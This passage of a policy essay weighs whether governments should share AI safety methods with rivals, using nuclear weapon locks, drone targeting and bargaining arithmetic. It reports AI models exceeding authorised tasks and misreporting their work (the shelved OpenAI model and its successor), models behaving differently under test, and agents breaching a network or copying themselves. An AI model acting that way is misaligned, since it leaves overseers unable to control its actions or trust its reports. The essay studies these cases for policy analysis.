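The clearest sign that locks can keep nuclear weapons deployed comes from the United States. In 1960 visitors from Congress found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft in Europe, with very few American guards to stop an ally from using them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the bombs instead of withdrawing them, and the number of American nuclear weapons in Europe kept rising for years. Kennedy already had strong political reasons to keep the weapons there, but without the locks he would have found the decision harder to defend to Congress.

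None of these histories shows a recipient raising its readiness because of American help. But they are weak evidence that help could never have that effect, since only Moscow received it, and Moscow was never in Pakistan's position.

### A lock for AI

The PAL appeals to people who want governments to cooperate on AI because a better lock on a rival's weapons reduces the danger of an accident and hardly increases the danger of a deliberate attack. Imbrie and Kania cited it in 2019. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, wanted to find an equivalent for AI, as did the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress on which he served.

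Most AI safety research is unlike a lock. The drone method serves both "never" and "always", because the same training helps the drone spare an airliner and hit a hidden tank. In the gas-field example, a method like this raises the rival's chance of winning, while a lock leaves that chance unchanged or lowers it slightly.

| Change to a rival's AI | Nearest nuclear equivalent | Effect on an attack that its commanders have ordered |
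|---|---|---|
| Drone cannot fire without a code from headquarters | PAL | None, or a failed attack if jamming blocks the code |
| Drone disarms itself outside a set area and time | Environmental sensing device | None, or a failed attack if the enemy fakes its position signal |
| AI agents under test cannot reach the internet | Guarded storage | None |
| Drone holds fire when the image is too poor to judge | Partly a sensing device | Fewer wrong targets hit, and some real ones missed |
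| Drone recognises objects through haze and netting | A more reliable and accurate warhead | More real targets hit |

The first three changes resemble what the United States shared with Moscow, but they would prevent only some of the accidents that worry an outsider. A PAL is a lock that stops people from using a weapon without authority. The captain of the *Vincennes* had that authority when he fired at Flight 655, as did the Patriot crews that shot down allied aircraft, so a lock would not have prevented those deaths. It would be more useful against failures like the breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents acted without authorisation.

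An AI system also keeps making choices after its owner unlocks it. A president makes one decision about a warhead, and the weapon then follows a path its designers can describe in advance, so a simple sensor can distinguish a missile's flight from a fall off a lorry. A drone searching for targets may make hundreds of decisions after take-off, and engineers have no comparably short description of a proper mission. Software that could reliably distinguish proper targets from improper ones would solve much of the problem of target recognition, and it would be very valuable to an air force.

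AI models also differ from warheads in that they can be copied. Someone who steals a warhead has to get past hardware buried inside it, while someone who steals a copy of an AI model may be able to retrain it until it no longer requires a code or refuses requests. A lock on an AI model might therefore restrain the owner's staff quite well but do little against a thief.

Ding's account of complexity suggests that simple safety methods might be easier to share than complex ones. A government could explain the idea of a firing code or an isolated test environment in a speech, as McNaughton explained the PAL, and a rival's engineers could build their own version without showing it to anyone. But making a particular targeting program robust may require access to its training data, its sensors and its record of mistakes. A rival would have to reveal its weapon's weaknesses to get that help, and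 an air force that suspected a hidden switch would probably prefer to do the work itself.

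## Economic evidence: from reliability to growth to leverage

A rival's banks, hospitals and factories could use a published safety method even if its air force refused foreign help with its targeting software. This would give the rival coercive advantage only if more dependable AI raised the country's output and the higher output let its government extract concessions. The best evidence on output comes from software companies, which adopted AI early and record almost everything their engineers do. The evidence on concessions is mostly historical.

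### Does unreliability hold firms back?

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey. At organisations with yearly revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent of respondents said they were scaling up AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves), up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet only 37 per cent of all respondents credited AI with any increase in their organisation's profits, about the same as before.

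Unreliable AI is one of many possible reasons why profits lagged behind use. About one in five respondents to McKinsey's survey said that running costs had limited the use of AI. The survey asked about inaccuracy as a risk that organisations were working to reduce, so we can't tell from the answers how much use it prevented. One of the report's contributors thinks the limiting factor is increasingly an organisation's "ability to absorb change". Nearly three-quarters of the most successful users had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the rest. However, McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns, and well-managed companies might have profited from AI even without them.

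He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, used company records to follow 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

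Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience, and the company reached its goal in the tenth month. Reviewers could not keep up, even though each handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Even so, the company did not have to reverse or repair a larger share of changes.

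Unreliable AI tools cost a company money because engineers have to spend more time reviewing the code. This company let people check less without waiting for more trustworthy tools, much as an armed force might field drones before they are ready. A shared reliability method would mostly have made checking cheaper and reduced hidden faults. According to He and colleagues, the company is an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools, and developers chose when to start using them. The study also measures the overall effect of AI tools, so it cannot isolate the effect of reliability. As the models improved during those months, they could do more and also made fewer mistakes.

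Other studies suggest that this company is not unusual in checking less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that human review tends to fall as signs of automation increase. Among the contributors it calls "fleet operators", people reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of pull requests, or 40 per cent in projects that were active throughout. But even before AI agents came into use, people had reviewed only about half of this group's work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review.

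Reviewers can approve code quickly and still check it carefully. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects accepted agents' pull requests faster than people's, perhaps because the changes were smaller and simpler. But reviewers wrote more comments on the work of four of the five agents than on human work.

#### Faster coding and slower releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared AI's effects at different stages of making software. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. The figures for coding and releases would be consistent if writing code had taken 36 of every 100 hours needed for a release, and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast while the rest took as long as before. The table assumes that the other 64 hours were divided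 equally between checking and tasks such as deciding what to build.

| | Writing | Checking | Other work | Total hours | Rise in releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 36 | 32 | 32 | 100 | – |
| With AI | 13 | 32 | 32 | 77 | 30% |
| AI that needs half the checking | 13 | 16 | 32 | 61 | 64% |
| AI that needs no checking | 13 | 0 | 32 | 45 | 123% |

On these assumptions, a method that halved the need for checking would more than double AI's effect on releases. If checking had taken 10 of the 64 hours, halving it would raise the effect only from 30 to 39 per cent. The gap between coding and releases is consistent with either assumption, so this study does not isolate the effect of reliability either. The flat downloads suggest that demand is another obstacle, and no safety method would increase people's demand for software.

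An experiment could separate these causes by giving randomly chosen firms a version of the same model that made fewer mistakes, or warned users about them better, and comparing their output with that of other firms. None of these studies ran such an experiment.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to sell GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because people could not control it well enough. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes internal tests in which the model went beyond its authorised tasks without asking and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* notes that the model wrote better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and could handle complex jobs by itself.

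Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety always involves a trade-off. A model that keeps asking permission wastes its user's time, and one that never asks may do something the user would have forbidden. Suppose an AI office assistant oversteps in one task out of 200, at an average cost of $1,000. The expected loss is $5 a task, so it is worth paying an employee $2.50 to confirm each task if this catches the mistakes. If a better method cut overstepping to one task in 2,000, the expected loss would fall to 50 cents and the company could stop paying for confirmations. For most businesses, the economic value of controllability probably comes from savings like this on supervision.

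OpenAI launched a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned release of the shelved model. In the meantime, customers could use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had presented as better than an earlier model at staying within its authorised scope. The shelving therefore delayed the economic benefits of an upgrade by a few weeks.

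It is less clear that OpenAI solved the problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the safety documents by the blogger thezvi, reports that in the company's tests the new model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most respects but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of misleading reports. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also warns that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, so developers can overestimate or underestimate how often it will misbehave in use.

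Customers now do part of the work of controlling models. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes instructions developers can give the model, such as to continue on reasonable assumptions when the results are reversible and to check before doing anything destructive.

OpenAI shelved the model while a Senate subcommittee was preparing a hearing on rogue AI agents and Florida's attorney general was suing the company, so the case does not show that customers would have refused to buy it. A rival under less scrutiny might have sold a similar model immediately, and in that case a shared method would mainly have prevented accidents. At a company as cautious as OpenAI, the method might have allowed the model to be released several weeks earlier.

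The same autumn, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, a decision it described as separate. Bloomberg reports that training resumed after the company cut off the models' internet access. A lab would need little or no help from a foreign laboratory to take such a simple precaution.

### How slowly a useful technology spreads

Even if safer AI makes individual firms more productive, a national economy may take decades to benefit. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which keep improving and have uses in many industries. He argues that a country rises by spreading such a technology more widely through its economy than its rivals do, whereas a common view is that it rises by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits. Spreading the technology depends on having many ordinary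 engineers who can adapt it, as well as a few brilliant scientists.

In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools through more of its industries and became the leading economy. A century later, Japan came to lead in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

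Electricity shows why the process is slow. Edison opened his power station in Manhattan in 1882, but electric motors still supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, and more than half only around 1920. Many owners began by replacing a steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came when they redesigned their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

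When a shared method takes years to raise a rival's output, less of the gain comes from sharing, because the rival may find the method itself in the meantime. Suppose a method would raise the rival's output by 2 per cent, with the gain building evenly over 20 years. If the rival would have found it three years later without help, sharing never puts its output more than 0.3 per cent above what it would have been, and the total gain over all years is 6 per cent of one year's output.

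AI may spread faster than electricity did. It reaches users through computers they already own, and the company that He and colleagues studied doubled one measure of its output in less than a year. But McKinsey found that the share of smaller organisations scaling up agents stayed at 22 per cent while the share of large ones rose. This gap fits Ding's emphasis on broad skills.

Ding's argument could imply that safety research won't help a country with too few engineers to adapt AI to its hospitals and factories, since a safety method would not supply them. But it could also imply the opposite, because dependable AI needs fewer experts to watch over it. A rural clinic with no computer staff can use a diagnostic program only if it works without them, so reliability research might help most where skills are scarce. Ding's historical cases do not test this possibility.

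### Who gets the gains

Some of a rival's economic gain goes to the people who trade with it. When a factory's costs fall, competition usually forces it to lower its prices, which also benefits foreign customers. AI companies also pass on some of their savings. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model costs developers 20 per cent less than GPT-6 Astra for the same amount of text.

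A large country, however, keeps most of the gain. Suppose a safety method is worth 100 a year to the rival's industries, which export a fifth of what they make and pass on 80 per cent of their savings in lower prices. Foreign buyers get 16, and the rival's own firms and consumers keep 84. If the sender buys a quarter of the exports, it gets 4. It could even lose if its companies sell the same goods and have to cut their prices to compete.

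Under Powell's approach, the rival's 84 should worry the sender only if the rival can use it to threaten something the sender values.

### Wealth and chokepoints

Economic leverage depends on whether customers can buy elsewhere, so a rich country can't necessarily make others obey it, and a small industry can sometimes give its government a great deal of leverage. Suppose the rival sells the sender 1 billion dollars' worth of a component each year, and the sender's factories need it to produce goods worth 50 billion. If the rival stopped selling, it would lose at most 1 billion, while the sender could lose up to 50 billion. But if the sender could buy the component from another country at twice the price, it would pay only an extra 1 billion, even though the rival is just as rich as before.

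Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars and weapons, show that such a threat can work. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply, although these metals are a tiny part of its exports. When China restricted exports of several of them in April 2025, some car factories in the United States and Europe soon stopped work. The United States later relaxed some of its own export restrictions as part of a deal.

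| What the rival gains | Effect on its income | Leverage over the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Better diagnoses in hospitals | Possibly large, but slow | Almost none |
| Cheaper production of common goods | Moderate, partly passed to buyers | Little while others sell them |
| Control of a component nobody else makes | Possibly small | Large until buyers find a substitute |
| A lasting lead across the whole economy | Very large | Large after years of military spending |

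Productivity can create a chokepoint by driving other suppliers out of business. Low Chinese prices helped to make American production of rare earths unprofitable, and the main American mine stopped digging in 2002. More than 20 years passed before Beijing used its position as forcefully as it has recently. A reliability method that made a rival's factories much cheaper to run could have the same effect in another industry, but the country that shared the method would have time to notice and could subsidise a second supplier.

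A rival might also sell the AI itself. Foreign banks and hospitals would be more willing to depend on its AI service if it rarely failed, and the rival's government could then threaten to cut them off. This threat works only against customers who use the model through the rival's computers. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a hospital with its own copy can keep using it, though it might lose updates.

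### When slow growth becomes power

The strongest case for caution is that a country with a large and lasting lead in productivity can pay for a stronger military without controlling any chokepoint. In 1890 the United States already had the world's largest economy, but its army had fewer than 30,000 soldiers. By the end of 1918 the army had nearly 4 million, and in the Second World War American factories built about 300,000 military aircraft.

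Liberman's *Trading with the Enemy* examines two cases that seem to support this fear: Britain's trade with Germany before 1914 and American trade with Japan before 1941. In both, a country helped enrich a rival that it later fought. But Liberman also warned that economic conflict can make a threat worse. Japan's dependence on American oil was a real chokepoint, but using it helped bring on the war. When the United States cut off the supply in 1941, Japanese leaders chose to attack while they still had fuel.

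To estimate the time involved in the gas-field example, suppose two countries start with equal economies and spend the same share of output on their armed forces, and each one's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined military spending. If the rival's economy grows one percentage point a year faster, its chance of winning reaches about 55 per cent after 20 years. That lets it demand about 3 if war would cost it 2, but nothing if war would cost it 10. If war would cost it 10, it would need about 41 years before it could make a credible demand, or about 14 if its economy grew three points faster.

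These periods assume that the sender does nothing. After 20 years of growing one percentage point a year more slowly than its rival, a sender that had been spending 3 per cent of its output on defence could match the rival's defence spending by raising its own to about 3.7 per cent of output.

How much of the rival's growth comes from shared safety research therefore matters a great deal. If AI adds three percentage points to the rival's annual growth and the shared methods account for a tenth of that, the methods alone would take about 135 years to make a threat credible when war would cost the rival 10. Their effect would add to any other advantages the rival was accumulating, so the combined threat could become credible much sooner. If the rival could not have used AI at all without the shared methods, they would account for all three points.

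## Which lines of safety research convert most readily

AI safety research ranges from camera software for drones to forms for reporting accidents, and a government could share some of it while keeping the rest secret. Nobody has measured how much coercive advantage a rival would gain from each kind, but several groups of experts have published reasoned judgements. They mostly agree that states can safely share rules and procedures, but disagree about sharing tests of what AI systems can do.

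### What experts would share

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and protocols are easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. They compared the four areas by the risks of joint research. The research might advance dangerous AI everywhere, or help a rival catch up. It might also expose secrets, because two countries that study how AI could attack digital infrastructure may have to tell each other how their own infrastructure works. A partner could also use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in software that both sides use.

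| Area | Example | A risk of working together |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and its weak points |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Governments push for standards that favour their own industries |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers for safety research | A partner uses them to build something harmful |
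| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack | Testers reveal techniques that make models more capable |

Verification usually confirms a claim that one side has already made, and protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft observe their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

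A rival is more likely to learn something new from evaluations. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers have to get its best performance, and some of the techniques they use are also useful outside testing. Telling language models to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved their results on many tasks.

Bucknall and colleagues did not assess robustness, interpretability or training from human feedback as separate areas. They also did not study the benefits of cooperation, so an area could do well in their comparison simply because work on it would achieve little.

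RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, describes three routes by which safety research can serve other purposes. Developers can use some methods directly, such as training from human feedback, which can make a model respect freedom and equality or repeat Communist Party ideology. They can repurpose others, for example by using a test of skill at cyberattacks to train a model to carry them out. Interpretability research may also produce insights that later lead to more efficient designs.

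RAND also warns that if AI became more robust and controllable, Chinese organisations would probably use it in more strategic roles, both civilian and military, which might make China a stronger competitor. Its armed forces might also rely on AI that was slightly safer but still unreliable, and a failure could start a crisis or cause a disaster that spread beyond China's borders. RAND therefore prefers nontechnical topics such as risk management and incident reporting, although it concedes that some of these could have the same effect.

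More than 100 participants from 11 countries took a more hopeful view at a conference in Singapore in April 2025. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes "areas of mutual interest" in which developers would benefit from sharing their work widely. These include certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. Song and colleagues make an exception for methods of drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system, because these methods could be too sensitive to share.

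The proposed model is the aircraft industry, where Boeing and Airbus compete but share safety information. The comparison suits hospital software better than military drones. An airliner crash can frighten passengers away from both companies, and neither company can use a safer airliner to threaten the other. Two countries that build fighter aircraft have much less reason to tell each other why their planes fail.

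*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that sharing much of what researchers learn often benefits everyone "at little to no competitive cost". Elsewhere it limits its case for cooperation to work outside sensitive intellectual property. But it also lists concerns about reliability and security among the leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents. If that is right, a country that removed these bottlenecks for a rival would speed up the rival's use of agents, and so hurt its own competitive position wherever agents raise output or help an army plan. The paper also excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, so its claim does not cover software built only to recognise targets.

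Brundage and Werner (2025) also favour cooperation in *America First Meets Safety First*, but they reject the simple rule of sharing all safety research and competing on all capabilities. They think safety and capabilities are too closely connected for such a rule, and that American and Chinese interests diverge most over relative gains and the distribution of power.

The sender may also learn something from an exchange. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could presumably learn similar things about the United States, and Bucknall and colleagues warn about this exposure.

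The experts who favour cooperation did not reach their views independently. Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on Bucknall and colleagues' paper and on both Singapore documents, and both documents cite that paper when they discuss mutual interest. None of these groups tested its judgement against real cases, such as by checking whether countries that received a safety method went on to field more weapons.

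### Four questions for each line of research

The evidence from theory, experiments and history suggests four questions to ask before sharing a method:

1. **Does the rival lack it?** If the rival already has the method, sharing it changes little.
2. **Would the rival hold back deployment without it?** If so, sharing may put a new system into use.
3. **Does it help a weapon work, or only stop misuse and error?** A method that only stops misuse and error adds little to an attack that commanders have ordered.
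4. **Would the averted accident spread beyond its user?** If the accident would harm only the rival, preventing it does little for the sender.

The table applies these questions to a technically advanced rival such as China. The answers are judgements, and several would change for a less advanced country.

| Line of research | Does the rival lack it? | Would it hold back without it? | Does it help a weapon work? | Would the accident spread? |
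|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust target recognition | In part; general methods are public | Sometimes | Yes, directly | Sometimes, as with an airliner |
| Calibrated uncertainty | In part; general methods are public | Sometimes | Yes, by avoiding wasted shots | Sometimes |
| Training from human feedback | No | Unlikely | Indirectly, through better planning and office tools | Mostly through criminal misuse |
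| Interpretability | In part; much is public | Rarely so far | Not directly, but it may lead to cheaper AI | Uncertain |
| Authorisation and shutdown mechanisms | Simple ones, no; complex ones, perhaps | Possibly | Very little | Often |
| Hazard evaluations | In part; the most sensitive tests are secret | Sometimes | Results, little; techniques for raising performance, yes | Yes, for pathogens and cyberattacks |
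| Incident reporting | It has its own rules but lacks foreign records | Unlikely | Little, unless a report reveals how to repair a fault | Often, if other countries use similar systems |

Robust target recognition is the easiest of these to convert into military power, because it directly improves a weapon's aim. The rival would gain more from help adapting it to a particular drone than from another general paper.

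Calibrated uncertainty is less harmless than it looks, because it can save ammunition as well as protect bystanders. Suppose a fleet of drones has ten missiles and fires at everything its software identifies as a tank, but only six in ten of these objects are tanks. It destroys six tanks and hits four other things. If better calibration let the drones recognise and skip three of every four false targets, six of every seven objects they fired at would be tanks. Given enough targets, the same ten missiles would destroy eight or nine tanks and hit one or two other things.

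The rival already has most of what it needs to train models with human feedback. OpenAI described the procedure in 2022, and Chinese companies have used similar methods for years. A government could still withhold its collections of human ratings, which cost money to gather. But RAND's example of Communist Party ideology shows why a rival might prefer to collect its own ratings.

A government would find it hard to screen interpretability research for military value, because other uses may emerge only later, as they did for induction heads. It would also struggle to keep the research from other countries, because researchers publish much of it for their colleagues at home.

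#### Keeping people in command

Authorisation and shutdown mechanisms have political support in both Washington and Beijing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". His wording leaves open whether a single drone strike would count as major. In the Chinese account that Rediff cites, Xi more generally urged the two countries to keep AI under human control.

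Each government could keep such a promise with locks it designed itself, so the agreement does not require them to share any. Shared research would be more useful for harder problems, such as stopping an AI agent that has copied itself to other computers. Such an accident could easily spread, and a better way to stop it would not make the agent more effective at the task its owner gave it. However, a cautious owner might be more willing to use powerful agents if there were a better way to stop them.

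#### What a test gives away

Hazard evaluations are harder to classify, because a government could share a result, a test or a technique. Song and colleagues think it would often be in a government's own interest to warn other countries that a new kind of model can help criminals make a pathogen. If it shared the test questions, a rival could also use them to measure its progress towards a dangerous capability. If it explained how its testers got the model to perform so well, the rival could improve its own models immediately.

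The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that, before the November summit, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. That could mean anything from a checklist to a detailed testing technique. Even a test meant to prevent misuse can reveal something useful to a rival. For example, Bengio and colleagues recommend simulations to test whether general-purpose vision models could help many people use or misuse autonomous drones. A rival that received the results would also learn which models were good enough for its own drones.

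#### What an incident report contains

The United States may learn more about incident reporting than it gives away. RAND noted in early 2025 that all three of China's existing regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how to do it. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. They therefore doubt there will be enough information to share through the incident channel agreed in September 2026.

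The two governments would also need to know what to report. The Straits Times quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash. Bucknall and colleagues suggest cooperating on a common definition.

An incident report can be useful without explaining the technical cause. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would urgently want to know that nobody had ordered an attack, but it would not need the code that let the agents escape. A detailed explanation of why a military drone failed would be riskier to send.

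### Two cases with numbers

The bargaining formula shows how the four answers combine. As in the original gas-field example, each state holds half of a field worth 100 and has an even chance of winning a war over it. The figures below are invented yearly amounts.

In the first example, the sender has a method for robust target recognition, and its rival is certain to field drones with or without it. The method would cut the drones' chance of shooting down an airliner from 5 to 1 per cent a year. The sender would lose 25 from each such disaster, so sharing the method cuts its expected loss by 1, from 1.25 to 0.25. But the method also helps the drones find hidden tanks, which raises the rival's chance of winning a war from 50 to 54 per cent. That increase is worth 4 to the rival, so if it would lose 2 by fighting, it can demand 4 − 2 = 2. Sharing leaves the sender 1 worse off, so it should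 keep the method secret.

Suppose the sender could share an authorisation lock instead. Without the lock, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody uses the drones for an unauthorised strike, which would cost the sender 50. The lock cuts this chance to 0.1 per cent and the sender's expected loss from 0.5 to 0.05. It does not help the rival carry out an attack that its commanders have ordered, so the rival cannot demand more than before. The sender gains 0.45 and should share the lock.

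The next table uses different assumptions. When the rival would otherwise have held its drones back, fielding them raises its chance of winning by four percentage points, whichever method the sender shares.

| Change in the assumptions | Sender's result from sharing target recognition | Sender's result from sharing the lock |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | +0.45 |
| War would cost the rival 10 | +1 | +0.45 |
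| The accident or strike would cost the sender three times as much | +1 | +1.35 |
| The accident or strike would harm only the rival | −2 | 0 |
| The rival would have held its drones back | −2.25 | −2.05 |
| The rival would have held its drones back, and war would cost it 10 | −0.25 | −0.05 |

If the rival will field its drones anyway and the other figures are unchanged, the sender should share the target-recognition method when the rival's loss from war is more than 3 or the sender's loss from each disaster is more than 50. Sharing the lock never leaves the sender worse off, whatever the size of these losses, because the lock does not help the rival fight.

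How much the sender loses by sharing the lock depends on the rival's plans for deployment. If the rival was holding back its drones for fear of unauthorised strikes, the lock would allow it to deploy a whole new fleet, and the sender would lose almost as much as it would by sharing target recognition.

The sender will rarely know for certain whether the rival would field the drones anyway. If the rival would lose 2 from a war, the sender should share the lock only if it thinks the chance that the rival would field them anyway is above 82 per cent. If the rival would lose 10, the cut-off falls to 10 per cent. For target recognition, the cut-off is 20 per cent if the rival would lose 10. If the rival would lose 2, the sender should withhold target recognition even if the rival is certain to field the drones.

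These results assume that the rival demands only the smallest concession it would accept and that there is no risk compensation.

The sender might also be able to share only part of a method. Suppose it keeps the software that sees through haze but shares a program that makes the drone hold fire when the image is too poor. This cuts the chance of hitting an airliner from 5 to 2 per cent, which is worth 0.75 to the sender. It also raises the rival's chance of winning by one percentage point, because the drones waste fewer missiles. That is not enough to make a threat credible when war would cost the rival 2, so the sender gets three-quarters of the safety benefit without making a concession, provided the rival cannot work out the rest of the method from the part it receives.

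### Would the rival find the method anyway?

RAND argues that secrecy could be important even if it preserves a lead of only a few months, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. It acknowledges that China has highly skilled AI researchers, who will probably discover most of the same methods eventually. Brundage and Werner similarly observed in 2025 that Chinese systems tended to match the best American ones some months later.

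The prospect that a rival will discover a method independently makes the decision to share it less important, but doesn't change whether sharing is right. If the rival would find the target-recognition method in four months, sharing it now prevents four months of accidents but gives the rival four months of extra leverage. In the original example, the sender saves a third of 1 and concedes a third of 2, so it still loses. If the rival would lose 10 in a war, the sender still gains. Both results are a third as large as they would be over a full year.

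Delaying a rival by a few months matters more if the sender can use the time to build a defense. Suppose the sender's engineers need six months to build decoys that fool the improved drones. If the sender shares the method now, the rival has an advantage for six months. If the sender refuses and the rival finds the method after four months, the advantage lasts two months. If the rival needs seven months, it never has an advantage. Refusing could make a permanent difference if the rival would have used the extra months to take a gas platform that it could then defend.

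Faster progress can also turn the same lead in time into a larger gap in capability. A country four months ahead has systems twice as capable as its rival's if AI capability doubles every four months, and sixteen times as capable if it doubles every month. But the rival's researchers would presumably use AI to speed up their own work, so the lead might not stay at four months. RAND's reply is also about leadership in AI generally, and a lead in one safety method matters less if the rival's systems would perform almost as well without it.

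The calculation spread the harm from delay evenly over the year, but operators may make more mistakes when a system is new, before they have learned its weaknesses. If half of a year's accidents would happen in the first four months, sharing the method at once would save the sender 0.5 instead of a third. That is still less than the concession in the original example, but the gap is smaller.

#### How long the lead might last

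The lag between the best models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how quickly knowledge spreads. The research group Epoch AI estimated this lag at about four months in 2026. Bengio and colleagues give a range of three to twelve months, depending on the capability. In the target-recognition example, the sender's loss from sharing would be 0.25 with a three-month lag and 1 with a twelve-month lag.

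These estimates compare the performance of open and closed models, so they do not measure the gap between China and the United States. American companies also release open models, and a Chinese laboratory may have a better model that it has not released. The lag in released models may also differ from the lag in research, since companies can use a model internally for months before they release it.

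The estimates also don't show how long a rival would need to discover a safety method. Someone who downloads a model gets its abilities without necessarily learning how its developers made it reliable. Recognising tanks under netting depends on military images that do not appear in public benchmarks, so a rival could match the best chatbots within four months and still be years behind at this task. It could also be ahead, if its armed forces had collected better images. The sender has no lead left to protect in general methods that researchers have already published, such as adversarial training.
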